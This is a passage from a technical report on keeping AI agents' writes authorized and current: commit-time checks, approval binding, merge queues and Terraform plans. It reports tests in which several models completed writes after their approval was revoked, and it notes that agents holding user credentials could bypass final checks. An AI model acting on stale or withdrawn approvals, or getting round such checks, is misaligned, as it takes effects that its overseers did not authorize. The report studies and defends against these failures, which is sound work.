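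The error lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. A correct check requires one justification that satisfies every condition (∃*J* ∀condition). The separate checks require only that each condition has some justification that satisfies it (∀condition ∃*J*). In SQL the faulty version might look quite reasonable:

```sql
EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM approvals
        WHERE ticket = 42 AND state = 'live')
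AND
EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM approvals
        WHERE ticket = 42 AND given_at_version = 8)
```

If one table holds all the facts, the query can be fixed by putting both conditions in the same subquery, so that a single row has to meet both. That isn't possible when an approval service supplies the grant and a ticket service supplies the version. Commit-time authorization therefore has each service sign its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The live grant then carries the identifier for approval 3 and the version-8 claim carries the identifier for approval 4, so the check fails because they don't match.

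The test works only if the services issue accurate claims. The mixture would pass if a service reused an identifier, or if it paired approval 3 with version 8 because the ticket was at version 8 when somebody asked. The test still allows legitimate work. If approval 4 were live again, its own claims would form a complete justification and the change could be committed.

Santos-Grueiro demonstrated pooling in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The mixed evidence failed the coherence test, but the write went through when the test was removed. The paper's examples of pooling are all constructed, so they show that the mistake is possible but not that any product makes it.

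### Closing the gap between two services

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, picks the first complete justification it finds and passes the request on. This check happens before the write, so the service that makes the write has to check the authority again as part of the write.

When another service holds the approval, CommitGate uses a single-use reservation like the one for the connection budget, except that the approval service issues it and it grants permission rather than capacity. The reservation specifies the exact effect, the ticket version and an expiry time, and the ticket service consumes it together with the write.

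A test compared this with simpler checks, using separate services for approvals and tickets. Five models each prepared a ticket update three times for every combination of case and defence, for a total of 300 requests. The approval then changed, but the ticket stayed at version 7.

| What happened to the approval | `If-Match` on the ticket | Reread both services, then write | CommitGate with a reservation |
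|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Commits | Commits | Commits |
| Lost before the final check | Commits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lost after the final check | Commits | Commits | Refuses |
| Lost, but another valid approval exists | Commits | Commits | Commits |

All fifteen runs in each cell ended the same way, but they aren't fifteen independent pieces of evidence, because the model had finished its part before the approval changed. The table shows what each check can detect.

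A drawback of reservations is that they can stay valid after the approval behind them is revoked. In one scripted case, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, and the ticket service would still accept the reservation at tick 12, though not at tick 13.

If the two services' clocks are each within ε of the true time, a reservation with a lifetime of τ can last at most τ + 2ε. It lasts that long when the approval service's clock is ε ahead as it sets the expiry time and the ticket service's clock is ε behind as it checks that time. A team that needs revocation to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or make the approval and the write part of one coordinated commit.

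A reservation with a short lifetime limits the exposure but can expire before the write arrives. With sixteen workers writing to different tickets from cloud machines, about 96% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all sixteen wrote to the same ticket, exactly one in sixteen requests succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because the successful write moved the ticket to a new version and the other reservations were still for the old one.

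*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses the same problem for outside providers such as email and payment services. If the provider can join the transaction, AID-Guard consumes the approval in the same transaction as the effect. If it can't, AID-Guard consumes the approval when it durably records the request as submitted, and a revocation stops the request only if it comes before that point. The approval stays consumed even if the provider's reply is lost, because the payment or email may have gone through and retrying could duplicate it.

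### What the Lean proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro checked the rule in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The main theorem is that every change in a history of commits had a complete, valid justification at the moment it committed, even if other people revoked approvals, changed versions or cancelled work along the way.

The theorem assumes that every protected write passes through the check, and that the check and the write happen in one indivisible step. Concluding that the approver gave a live grant at the resource's current version also requires honest services, unique identifiers and unforgeable claims. Of the 139 theorems, 20 are counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. One shows that a system can commit an unauthorized change if the owner revokes the justification after the system selects it but before the write.

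The proofs take the policy as given, so they offer no protection when nobody declared a condition that mattered. Predicate guards have the same limitation. The proofs also assume that version numbers never return to an earlier value, which rules out the ABA problem. They don't cover crash recovery or show that the Python services behave like the model. In a separate test, a faulty component reported stale evidence as current, and all three of CommitGate's early checks accepted it.

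### Seventeen fixed flaws in agent products

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro reviewed published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Before reading them, Santos-Grueiro decided to count an advisory if it named a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy. Seventeen advisories met these criteria, and another four were too ambiguous to include.

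In twelve of the seventeen cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval had named, displayed or recorded something narrower than or different from what the product then did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a file, a configuration entry or a policy. The vendors classified four of those five as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws, and none of the twelve.

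By this count, most approval failures had nothing to do with timing, and an atomic check of the wrong facts would not have prevented them. Fourteen of the fixes check something that commit-time authorization always requires, such as the scope of the grant or the exact request. The other three check a premise, which commit-time authorization would have covered only if someone had thought to declare it.

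The seventeen advisories can't give a failure rate, because thirteen concern OpenClaw, and a product that publishes more advisories will contribute more cases whether or not it has more flaws. The classification is also Santos-Grueiro's own, although a language model that independently coded twelve of the cases agreed on eleven. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a related flaw that affected several coding agents and became public in September 2026. It shows that a pinned revision protects only if the software compares the installed files with it.

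Some frameworks leave the final check to the developer. Neither LangChain's approval feature nor the software kit for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rechecks the approval or outside state when an approved tool runs. OpenAI's kit for building agents does look up the approval decision again then, and ties it to the specific call and its arguments.

### Models with and without notice of a change

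Santos-Grueiro tested whether a model stops by itself when it learns that an approval has been withdrawn. The test used eighteen tasks that end in a lasting write, such as a ticket update. The instructions allowed the write only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner of one of the facts involved changed it. The agent either got no signal, received a factual notice, or had a status tool that it could choose to use.

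| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures count runs with no guard in place in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized write. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the remaining requests.

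The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the route, and the agent could not find out without a signal. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but most models still completed more than half of those runs with an unauthorized write.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's fifteen failures with notices happened because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

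In a simpler experiment, the models received an explicit flag that a required fact was no longer valid and had to either commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless controls.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect these failures. Santos-Grueiro added an approval to three tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to a shop, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all twelve runs. The official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the shop's database.

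### Publishing code after a revocation

The OpenHands tasks are closer to everyday software work. Agents fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested their code, saved it as a Git commit and asked a release service to publish it. The service kept separate approvals for production and for staging, a trial environment. In some runs, the owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it.

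GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in each condition, for a total of twelve runs per condition. When the service checked only the resource, it applied all twelve production writes whose approval had been revoked, because it never checked the approval. Protected publication checked the approval in the same Git transaction that moved the production branch. It applied none of the revoked writes and all twelve writes in the runs without a revocation. All the code passed its tests, including the code that no longer had approval, so the tests did not reveal the missing approval.

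When refused after a silent revocation, the three models published to staging in eleven of the twelve protected runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this shows that the agents could follow a permitted alternative but doesn't show whether they would have found one themselves. None of them checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval.

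The LangChain test depends very little on the model's judgement. LangChain pauses when the model requests a write, waits for a person's approval and then runs the tool. If the owner changes something during the pause, the model has no turn in which to notice, so a better model would have made no difference. Across five models, 23 unprotected runs reached such a change, and LangChain applied all 28 writes involved. In the matching runs, an adapter that checked current authority blocked all 28.

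In one case, an approval went out of date without any outside interference. All five models put two ticket updates into a single message, and the approver approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first update moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date before that update ran. LangChain applied the second update for all five models, while the adapter refused it each time. The adapter also refused a few harmless writes because somebody had edited a field the agent never read, which is a known drawback of binding to the version of a whole record.

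CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, compared with simpler code applying the same policy. The full path, which includes issuing and consuming a reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond on average. The sub-millisecond figures measure only the time added by CommitGate's general-purpose checker, so a team that now has no check between services would add most of the 47 to 57 milliseconds.

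### Binding an approval to exact content

A team can get much of this protection without CommitGate. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, recommends that the agent first write out the exact effect it intends. The person then approves a digest of that description instead of a goal such as "tidy up the old tickets". For ticket 42, the description might be:

```json
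{
  "operation": "set_status",
  "target": "ticket 42",
  "content": {"status": "closed"},
  "preconditions": {"version": 8}
}
```

The approval has to cover all of these fields. If it covered only a digest of the content, the agent could send the same content to a different target. The approval record also needs the approver's identity, an expiry time (fifteen minutes in the slides) and a single-use number. If anything in the description changes, the agent has to prepare a new one and ask for approval again.

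The slides recheck these facts just before execution, but in separate statements, which again amounts to a preflight check. Where the approvals and the tickets share a database, one transaction can consume the approval and make the change:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET state = 'used'
WHERE  id = 5 AND state = 'live'
  AND  intent_digest = :digest
  AND  expires_at > clock_timestamp();

UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed', version = version + 1
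WHERE  id = 42 AND version = 8;
COMMIT;
```

The runtime must compute `:digest` itself from the request it is about to run, and roll back unless each update changes exactly one row. A revocation changes "live" to "revoked" under the same condition, so only one of the two updates can succeed, as with an expiring reservation. The approved description includes the ticket's version, so facts from two approvals can't mix.

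Banks had similar rules before AI agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the code a customer uses to confirm an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept it only once. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the list of payees, which doesn't by itself fix how much each payee receives. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a software security foundation's guide for developers, adds that the last check should be tied to execution to prevent TOCTOU flaws.

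Google Cloud's Binary Authorization is a partial equivalent in software deployment. A person or a build system signs a statement that contains an image's registry path and digest, and the platform checks the signature at deployment. Among agent products, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes tying an approved command to its directory, arguments and environment, and where possible to one file. If that file changes after the approval, the command doesn't run. OpenClaw calls the file check "best-effort" because a script can load other files. It refuses to grant the approval if it can't identify exactly one file.

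A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify which artifact Alice saw or which policy applied, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits*. Their design instead stores each approval as a structured record that software checks before the action. If the reviewer edits the change while approving it, the record applies to the edited version. They have tested the design only by replaying records of past work, not in a running approval system.

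Their design also fixes the policy version when the transaction begins and checks the approval against that version at commit. This makes the decision easy to audit. But if somebody tightens the policy while the reviewer is reading, the old rules still govern that commit. Commit-time authorization would test the current policy instead, if the team had declared it as one of the conditions.

These checks all fail if the agent can bypass them. Bindschaedler and colleagues require that only the component making the final check has the credential for the action. They note that coding agents typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could call the merge or deployment service directly.

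Requiring exact approvals can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. In tests of AID-Guard, the strictest setting, which allows only effects on an exact approved list, cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. Standing permissions such as "always allow" can work with commit-time authorization if the approval service records their exact scope and derives a grant for each effect from that record. In the scheme in UT Austin's slides, external effects such as deployments and emails need exact human approval, deletions need two people or an emergency procedure, and agents can edit their own working copy and run tests without asking.

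## Code changes tested on one revision and merged into another

Binding an approval to exact content ensures that the change itself stays the same, but source code rarely goes live alongside the same code it was tested with. An agent usually works on its own branch, a separate line of revisions, and then opens a pull request, a request to merge that branch into a shared target branch such as `main`. Meanwhile, other people's changes reach `main`. A Git commit's identifier is a hash of its contents and history, so it always refers to the same revision. A branch name refers to the branch's newest revision, called its head.

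| Step | Snapshot | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The file's contents at that moment | A formatter, a person or another agent edits the file |
| The agent runs tests | The working tree, meaning the files on disk | Later edits, or a new file the agent forgets to include in its Git commit |
| A reviewer approves | The head of the proposed branch | Another push to that branch |
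| A server tests the pull request | The proposed branch, often combined with the target branch as it stood when the run began | Another merge into the target |
| A release system deploys | The built artifact, such as a container image | A rebuild, or a name that now refers to a different artifact |

### Files that change between the read and the edit

Claude Code, a coding agent, edits a file by replacing an exact passage of old text with new text, both supplied by the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the old text must appear in the file exactly once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. If the file has changed since the model read it, the edit can still go ahead as long as the old text matches the current contents exactly and unambiguously. The result then includes a note that the file has other changes. If the old text no longer matches, the model has to read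 the file again.

This works like a predicate guard with a single condition, that the passage the agent is replacing is still in the file. Suppose both connection pools from the earlier example are in one file, and the agent replaces `pool_a: 200` with `pool_a: 300`. If an engineer has just changed `pool_b` to 300, the old text for `pool_a` is still there, so the edit applies and the total is 600. The note about other changes arrives only after the edit.

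*Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside analysis, describes a stricter earlier design that checked the file twice, once before the tool asked the user for permission and again just before the write. Both checks compared the file's modification time with the time of the last read. If the times differed but the model had read the whole file, the tool also compared the contents, because antivirus and cloud-sync programs can change the modification time without changing the text.

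Claude Code ran the second check and the write without running any of its other tasks in between, so the two steps were atomic with respect to those tasks. The operating system could still let an editor or a separate agent write to the file between them. Ordinary file systems have no conditional write, which would replace a file's contents only if they hadn't changed. Renaming a new file over an old one replaces it in a single step, but doesn't check what the old one contained. The current documentation doesn't guarantee protection against other programs either.

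The edit tool in *oxi-agent 0.32.0*, a small open-source agent, hashes the file, compares the hash with the expected one, and then reads the file again to make the edit. A comment in the source code describes the gap between the check and the edit as "minimal". A queue keeps the agent's own edits to a file from overlapping, but it doesn't stop other programs from changing the file during that gap.

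Claude Code's Write tool replaces an entire file. Newer models can use it on an existing file they haven't read in the session, if reading it wouldn't require a permission prompt. When a model does this, there is no earlier version to compare with, and the write can erase work the model never saw.

These tools check only the file they are editing, so the model itself has to check whether somebody has changed the surrounding code. *SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tested nine coding models by having a simulated user edit relevant code partway through a task, and it lists detecting such changes among the abilities that models still need to improve. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository avoids most of these collisions, but then the agents' changes are not combined until the merge.

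### A clean merge that breaks the code

Suppose `main` is at revision M1 and contains a function called `pool_size`. Change A renames the function and updates every existing call. Change B, which another agent writes at the same time, adds a report that calls the function by its old name.

```python
# pools.py after change A
def pool_limit(service):          # was pool_size
    return settings[service]

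# report.py, a new file in change B
from pools import pool_size
def total():
    return pool_size("A") + pool_size("B")
```

| Revision | Textual conflict | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| M1 with A | None | Pass |
| M1 with B | None | Pass |
| M1 with A and B | None | Fail, because `report.py` can't import `pool_size` |

Git merges two branches by comparing each with their common ancestor. It reports a conflict when both changed the same lines, or when one deleted a file that the other edited. A and B touch different files, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict.

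The result is write skew. A's read set includes every call to `pool_size`, and B adds another, while B's read set includes the function's definition, which A changes. If A had gone first, B's author would have seen the new name, and if B had gone first, the rename would have covered the report. Git's merge resembles snapshot isolation in that it compares only what each side wrote, not what it read.

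### What each safeguard compares

Suppose change B has passed its tests on M1, and its branch head is B1. Change A then merges, which moves `main` to M2.

Git supports conditional writes to a reference, which records the revision a branch name points to. The command `git update-ref refs/heads/main NEW OLD` moves `main` to NEW only if it still points to OLD. To protect the merge, the runtime can combine B1 with M1, test the result, and move `main` to that result only if `main` is still at M1. Here `main` has moved to M2, so Git rejects the update, and the runtime has to combine B1 with M2 and test again. An ordinary push has the same effect, because by default Git rejects a push that would drop M2 from the branch.

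An agent that has rewritten its own branch can use `--force-with-lease` to overwrite the remote copy only if that copy is still at the expected revision. If the command doesn't name that revision, Git uses its local record of the remote branch, which any `git fetch` updates. An agent that fetches a colleague's push and then forces its own version over it will therefore pass the check, even if its version lacks the colleague's work. Naming the expected revision in the command avoids this mistake, which is the same as fetching a version number just before a conditional write.

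When a runtime merges a pull request, GitHub lets it specify the head revision it expects, and refuses the merge if somebody has pushed to the pull request's branch since that revision. In the example, nobody has pushed to that branch, so B1 still matches, the merge goes ahead, and `main` breaks.

GitHub can also dismiss an approval when the pull request's diff changes. Merging A doesn't alter B's diff, so B keeps its approval.

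A team can require a proposed branch to be up to date before it merges, meaning it contains the target's newest revision. B's agent then has to bring M2 into its branch, the required tests run again, and the import error appears. The drawback is that each merge makes the other waiting pull requests outdated, so their tests must run again. If 20 pull requests are ready at once, the total can reach 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs. If merges arrive faster than the tests finish, some pull requests may never merge.

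A merge queue automatically builds a temporary revision from the target branch, the pull requests ahead in the queue and the new pull request, then tests the combination. If the tests pass, the queue moves the target branch to the tested revision.

| Safeguard | Fixes the proposed branch? | Fixes the target? | Outcome for change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--force-with-lease` on the agent's branch | Yes, while the agent pushes | No | `main` breaks |
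| Expected head revision at merge | Yes | No | `main` breaks |
| Dismissal of old approvals | Yes, for the approved diff | Only if the target's change alters that diff | `main` breaks |
| Expected-old-value update of `main` to a tested merge | Yes | Yes | Git refuses, and the next test fails |
| Required up-to-date branch, with required tests | Yes | Yes | The repeated test fails |
| Merge queue | Yes | Yes | The test in the queue fails |

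The last three stop the error only if a test loads `report.py` and nobody has permission to push straight to `main`. They cover all the code a change could depend on without anyone having to list a read set. However, as with the global guard in the earlier experiments, even a spelling correction in an unrelated file forces a new test.

### Uber's SubmitQueue

Uber had this problem well before coding agents were common. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) describes a week in which the main branch of Uber's iOS code passed all its build steps only 52% of the time, even though engineers had tested their changes individually before merging them.

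"Keeping Master Green at Scale" calls two changes potentially conflicting if both touch the same logical part of the repository. A conflict is real if the new change passes its checks alone, the earlier changes pass without it, and the combination fails. Over nine months of iOS and Android work at Uber, the chance of a real conflict was 5% with two potentially conflicting changes and 40% with sixteen. A change that was one to ten hours behind the main branch had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it.

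A queue that tested one change at a time would have prevented the breakages, but with a thousand changes a day at 30 minutes each, the last one would wait more than 20 days. Uber's SubmitQueue instead guesses which changes will pass and tests combinations of them in parallel. Suppose *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are waiting in that order. While the queue tests *C*₁ alone, it can also test *C*₁ with *C*₂, and all three together. If *C*₁ fails, those last two results are useless, and the queue must test *C*₂ without *C*₁. Only *n* of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible builds for *n* changes will be needed.

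SubmitQueue starts with the builds it is most likely to need. For the build with all three changes, that probability is

*P*(needed) = *P*(*C*₁ passes) × [*P*(*C*₂ passes) − *P*(*C*₁ and *C*₂ conflict)].

If each change has a 90% chance of passing alone and the first two have a 5% chance of conflicting, the chance that both pass together is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%. A build of *C*₂ without *C*₁ is useful only if *C*₁ fails, which has a 10% chance. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past changes. A wrong estimate wastes a build but can't cause an untested combination to be merged.

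Changes that can't affect each other skip this process and merge independently. To find them, SubmitQueue divides the code into build targets and gives each a hash that covers its source files and everything it depends on. Two changes conflict if both alter the same target, but that test alone would miss the renamed function. If `pools` and `report` are separate targets, A alters `pools` and B creates `report`, so they have no altered target in common. The full test therefore compares the altered targets and their hashes, δ, with the changes applied separately and together:

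δ(*H* + *A*) ∪ δ(*H* + *B*) ≠ δ(*H* + *A* + *B*)

*H* is the current main branch. `report` depends on `pools`, so its hash with both changes applied differs from its hash with B alone. The two sides are therefore unequal, and SubmitQueue treats A and B as conflicting. Only 7.9% of iOS changes altered the dependencies between targets, so the comparison that takes less computation was enough for the rest.

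With 500 changes an hour and 500 build machines, typical waits were about 1.2 times those of an ideal queue given every outcome in advance. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues reported that the main branches had stayed green since SubmitQueue launched. By 2025, it was handling tens of thousands of changes a month across six large repositories (*CI at Scale*, 2025). Uber has since cut its computing resources for testing by 53% and waiting times by 37%.

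### Conflicts among agents' pull requests

Agents make overlapping work more common. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another in the same repository. They then merged one pair from each of 716 repositories. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs by different products.

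The difference between products may come largely from the repositories that use several of them. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The conflict rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). Subramanian and colleagues no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

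The same follow-up shows that assigning agents to different files doesn't guarantee even a clean merge. Of 167 textual conflicts, 79 involved pull requests with no edited file in common. A pull request's list of edited files shows how it differs from its own starting point, but Git compares both branches with their common ancestor. If one branch started from a later revision, it also carries other people's changes, which can conflict with the second branch. When Subramanian and colleagues applied only the agents' own edits to the common ancestor, all 48 pairs they could reconstruct merged cleanly. They recommend running the merge check on every pair where it is quick, since a local check took a median of 0.02 seconds.

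In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated 107,026 merges of AI agents' pull requests into their target branches, and 27.67% produced conflicts. The conflict rate was about 10% for the smallest pull requests (a median of 2 changed lines) and nearly 30% for a group with a median of 25. The sample contained only unmerged pull requests, and conflicts are one reason pull requests go unmerged, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower.

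All these figures count textual conflicts, which Git reports by itself. For failures like the renamed function, the best evidence comes from Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. They ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined. If *F*_A and *F*_B are the tests that fail with each change alone, and *F*_AB those that fail with both, the measure of interference is

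Δ = |*F*_AB \ (*F*_A ∪ *F*_B)|,

the number of tests that fail only when the changes meet.

In one experiment, a script changed a helper function in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that called it. The script renamed the helper, added a required argument or changed the type of value it returned. The changes merged without conflicts, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a message describing the finished change, 82% of runs recovered.

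In contrast, pairs of real, reviewed Django pull requests interfered with each other in only 1 of 834 runs. An earlier round of grading had found far more interference, mainly because it ran both sets of tests on the combined code but only one set on each change alone, so a test that one change broke by itself looked like a conflict. Developers and reviewers had probably made these pull requests compatible before merging them, so the low rate doesn't mean that parallel agents are safe. Nobody has measured how often agents' changes interfere with each other before review.

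Better text merging doesn't help with this problem. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), agents write into a shared document that automatically combines simultaneous edits, so textual conflicts can't occur. An inspection of 60 runs still found duplicate declarations, mismatched types and broken references. The paper estimates the rate of these errors at 5% to 10%, but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same measure.

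### A merge queue that undid earlier changes

A merge queue is itself software that writes to the target branch. On 23 April 2026, GitHub's queue began producing incorrect revisions for teams that used squash merging, which condenses each pull request into a single Git commit. When a group contained several pull requests, later merges undid the changes from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected pull requests.

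An update to how GitHub's merge queue chose the common ancestor for a merge caused the corruption, according to *The Silent Merge Queue Corruption That Hit 658 GitHub Repos*. GitHub had meant to keep the update switched off, but the switch didn't cover squash merges. No automatic check tested whether merges were correct, and GitHub learned of the problem from customers after about three and a half hours. The original Git commits survived, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically.

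Ordinary tests can miss this kind of error because a merge that removes an earlier feature also removes the tests that came with it. Comparing each pull request's reviewed diff with the diff that reached the target would have revealed the unexpected deletions.

### TomasuLLM

SubmitQueue starts builds before it is clear whether they will be needed. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the tool calls of a single agent. Compilers and test suites can take minutes, and the agent normally waits for each result before choosing its next step. TomasuLLM uses that time to run the calls it predicts the agent will make.

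A small model guesses the next tool call. Another model guesses the result, so that the first can keep planning ahead. The runtime carries out each guessed call in a private copy of the workspace, where its writes affect nothing else. Once the main agent has chosen its next call, the runtime can use the finished result if four checks pass:

*V*_reuse = *V*_act ∧ *V*_dep ∧ *V*_record ∧ *V*_effect

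- *V*_act: the agent has asked for exactly this call.
- *V*_dep: everything the call read is still current, and any file it looked for and didn't find is still absent.
- *V*_record: the recorded output is intact and has the form that the tool's rules require.
- *V*_effect: the call's changes can still apply to the workspace.

If a check fails, the runtime discards the copy and runs the call normally. The guessed result never counts as evidence, because the agent receives only output from a real run.

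*V*_dep is close to Kung and Robinson's validation. TomasuLLM builds the read set by tracing the file operations of each command and its child processes, so neither the model nor the programmer has to declare it. It also records failed lookups, which lets it catch files that somebody creates later. These files are equivalent to the new rows that row locks miss in a database.

TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as running every call in sequence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. On 18 much longer coding tasks, it averaged 1.27 times as fast. The agent solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without it. Guessing ahead used nearly as much GPU time as the main agent did.

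An audit of 4,010 validation records from the long tasks found no result that the checks had wrongly accepted. Yu and colleagues put the upper bound on the true rate of such errors at 0.075%, because at that rate a random sample of this size would contain none about 5% of the time. The audit alone can't show that the checks would catch a rare kind of error, so the researchers also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a stale file or a renamed directory. TomasuLLM caught or avoided all of them.

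The system avoids the hardest cases by not running them early. Its tracing doesn't reach remote services, database internals or background programs outside the command's own processes, so it normally delays calls that depend on these until their turn in the sequence. Each task also has its own sandbox, where colleagues aren't making changes between validation and commit. The checks don't cover another person's merge into `main`, so the finished change still needs a test against the current version of that branch.

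One of the planted dependencies involved a server that was still running old code. Editing a server's files doesn't change the program already in memory, so a test can run against a version that is no longer on disk. TomasuLLM records which version each server has loaded and delays a test until the restart it depends on has finished.

### From the tested revision to the running artifact

Production servers usually run an artifact built from a revision, not the repository's files themselves. A build system makes the artifact, often a container image that packages the program with the libraries it needs, and stores it in a registry. Testing a revision protects production only if the servers run the artifact built from that revision.

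An image can be referred to by a tag, such as `pools:release`, which somebody can move to another image, or by a digest, which identifies its exact contents. Suppose the build system builds an image from revision M2 and tags it `release`, and the image passes its tests. Before the deployment starts, a second build moves the tag to an image from M3.

| Deployment request | Image the servers receive |
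|---|---|
| `pools:release` | The one from M3, which nobody has tested yet |
| `pools@sha256:4f1c…` | The one from M2 that passed |

The tag has the same weakness as the path name in the Unix file race, so two servers that fetch the same tag an hour apart can run different code. A digest also rules out altered contents, which a file descriptor doesn't.

Rebuilding a tested revision can produce an artifact that differs from the one that passed, because a library or base image may have changed between the two builds. The team should therefore build once, test that artifact and deploy it by digest. A merge queue can do the first two steps before the merge. *Time keeps marching on while developing a branch for merging and history* suggests holding back the queue's artifacts until its tests pass and releasing them when the change merges, which also removes the usual wait between merge and release.

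The digest identifies the image but not the revision it came from, so the build system has to keep a trustworthy record that links them. The digest also doesn't stop a delayed job from deploying yesterday's tested image over today's, much as a delayed process installed an old plan in the DynamoDB outage. To prevent that, the deployment system has to check, as part of the change, that the version now running is the one the job was meant to replace.

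## Configuration plans applied to systems that have moved

A running program also depends on servers, networks, databases and settings. Many teams describe these in configuration files and use a tool to change the system to match the files. HashiCorp's Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, works with three versions of the same system.

| Version | Where it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | Configuration files, usually kept in Git | Pool A should be 300 |
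| Recorded state | A state file that Terraform updates after each change | Pool A was 200 after the last run |
| Live system | The cloud service itself | Pool A is 200 now |

HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* uses "drift" for a recorded state that no longer matches the live system. It warns that Terraform can destroy or recreate resources unintentionally when it tries to reconcile the two.

### Terraform's plan and apply

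Changing a system with Terraform normally takes two steps. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the live objects, compares them with the configuration, and proposes the actions that would make them match. `terraform apply` then carries out those actions.

The `-out` option saves the plan to a file so somebody can review it before it is applied. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains that the file contains the full configuration, the state the plan applies to and the input variables. When the runtime passes this file to `terraform apply`, Terraform carries out the plan without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the file counts as approval, even if the plan deletes resources.

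A saved Terraform plan works like an approval bound to exact content. During apply, Terraform recomputes the result of each change, and every value known in the original plan must stay the same.

Many teams instead review a speculative plan, a preview attached to a pull request, and let Terraform make a new plan after the merge. The new plan uses more recent information, but it can contain changes that nobody reviewed if the system has drifted since the preview. With a saved plan, the reviewer sees exactly what Terraform will do, but the system may change before the plan is applied.

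Terraform checks whether a saved plan is stale before applying it. kansberry asked how the check works in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. According to the answer, every snapshot of the recorded state has a serial number, which rises with each new snapshot, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same throughout a series of snapshots. The plan file includes both, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if either differs from that of the latest snapshot.

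HashiCorp's *State Locking* explains that Terraform locks the recorded state during every operation that could write to it, if the storage system supports locking, and stops if it can't get the lock. The lock lasts for one operation, so it doesn't cover the hours a plan may spend waiting for review. The serial number covers that period, and the lock keeps other Terraform runs from updating the state during the apply step. An agent removes the lock's protection if it uses `-lock=false` or forces open a lock that another run still holds.

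The serial number tracks the version of the whole state file, so if one run changes a single server, every other saved plan based on that file becomes stale, including plans for unrelated resources. HashiCorp therefore recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time. Its hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if another run changes the state first, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

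### An unchanged record and a changed system

Editing a resource in a cloud provider's web console changes the live system but not Terraform's record, so the record's serial number stays the same. Suppose an agent plans to increase the size of pool A, but while the plan is waiting, an engineer reduces it because the database is overloaded.

| Time | Event | Desired A | Recorded A | Serial | Live A |
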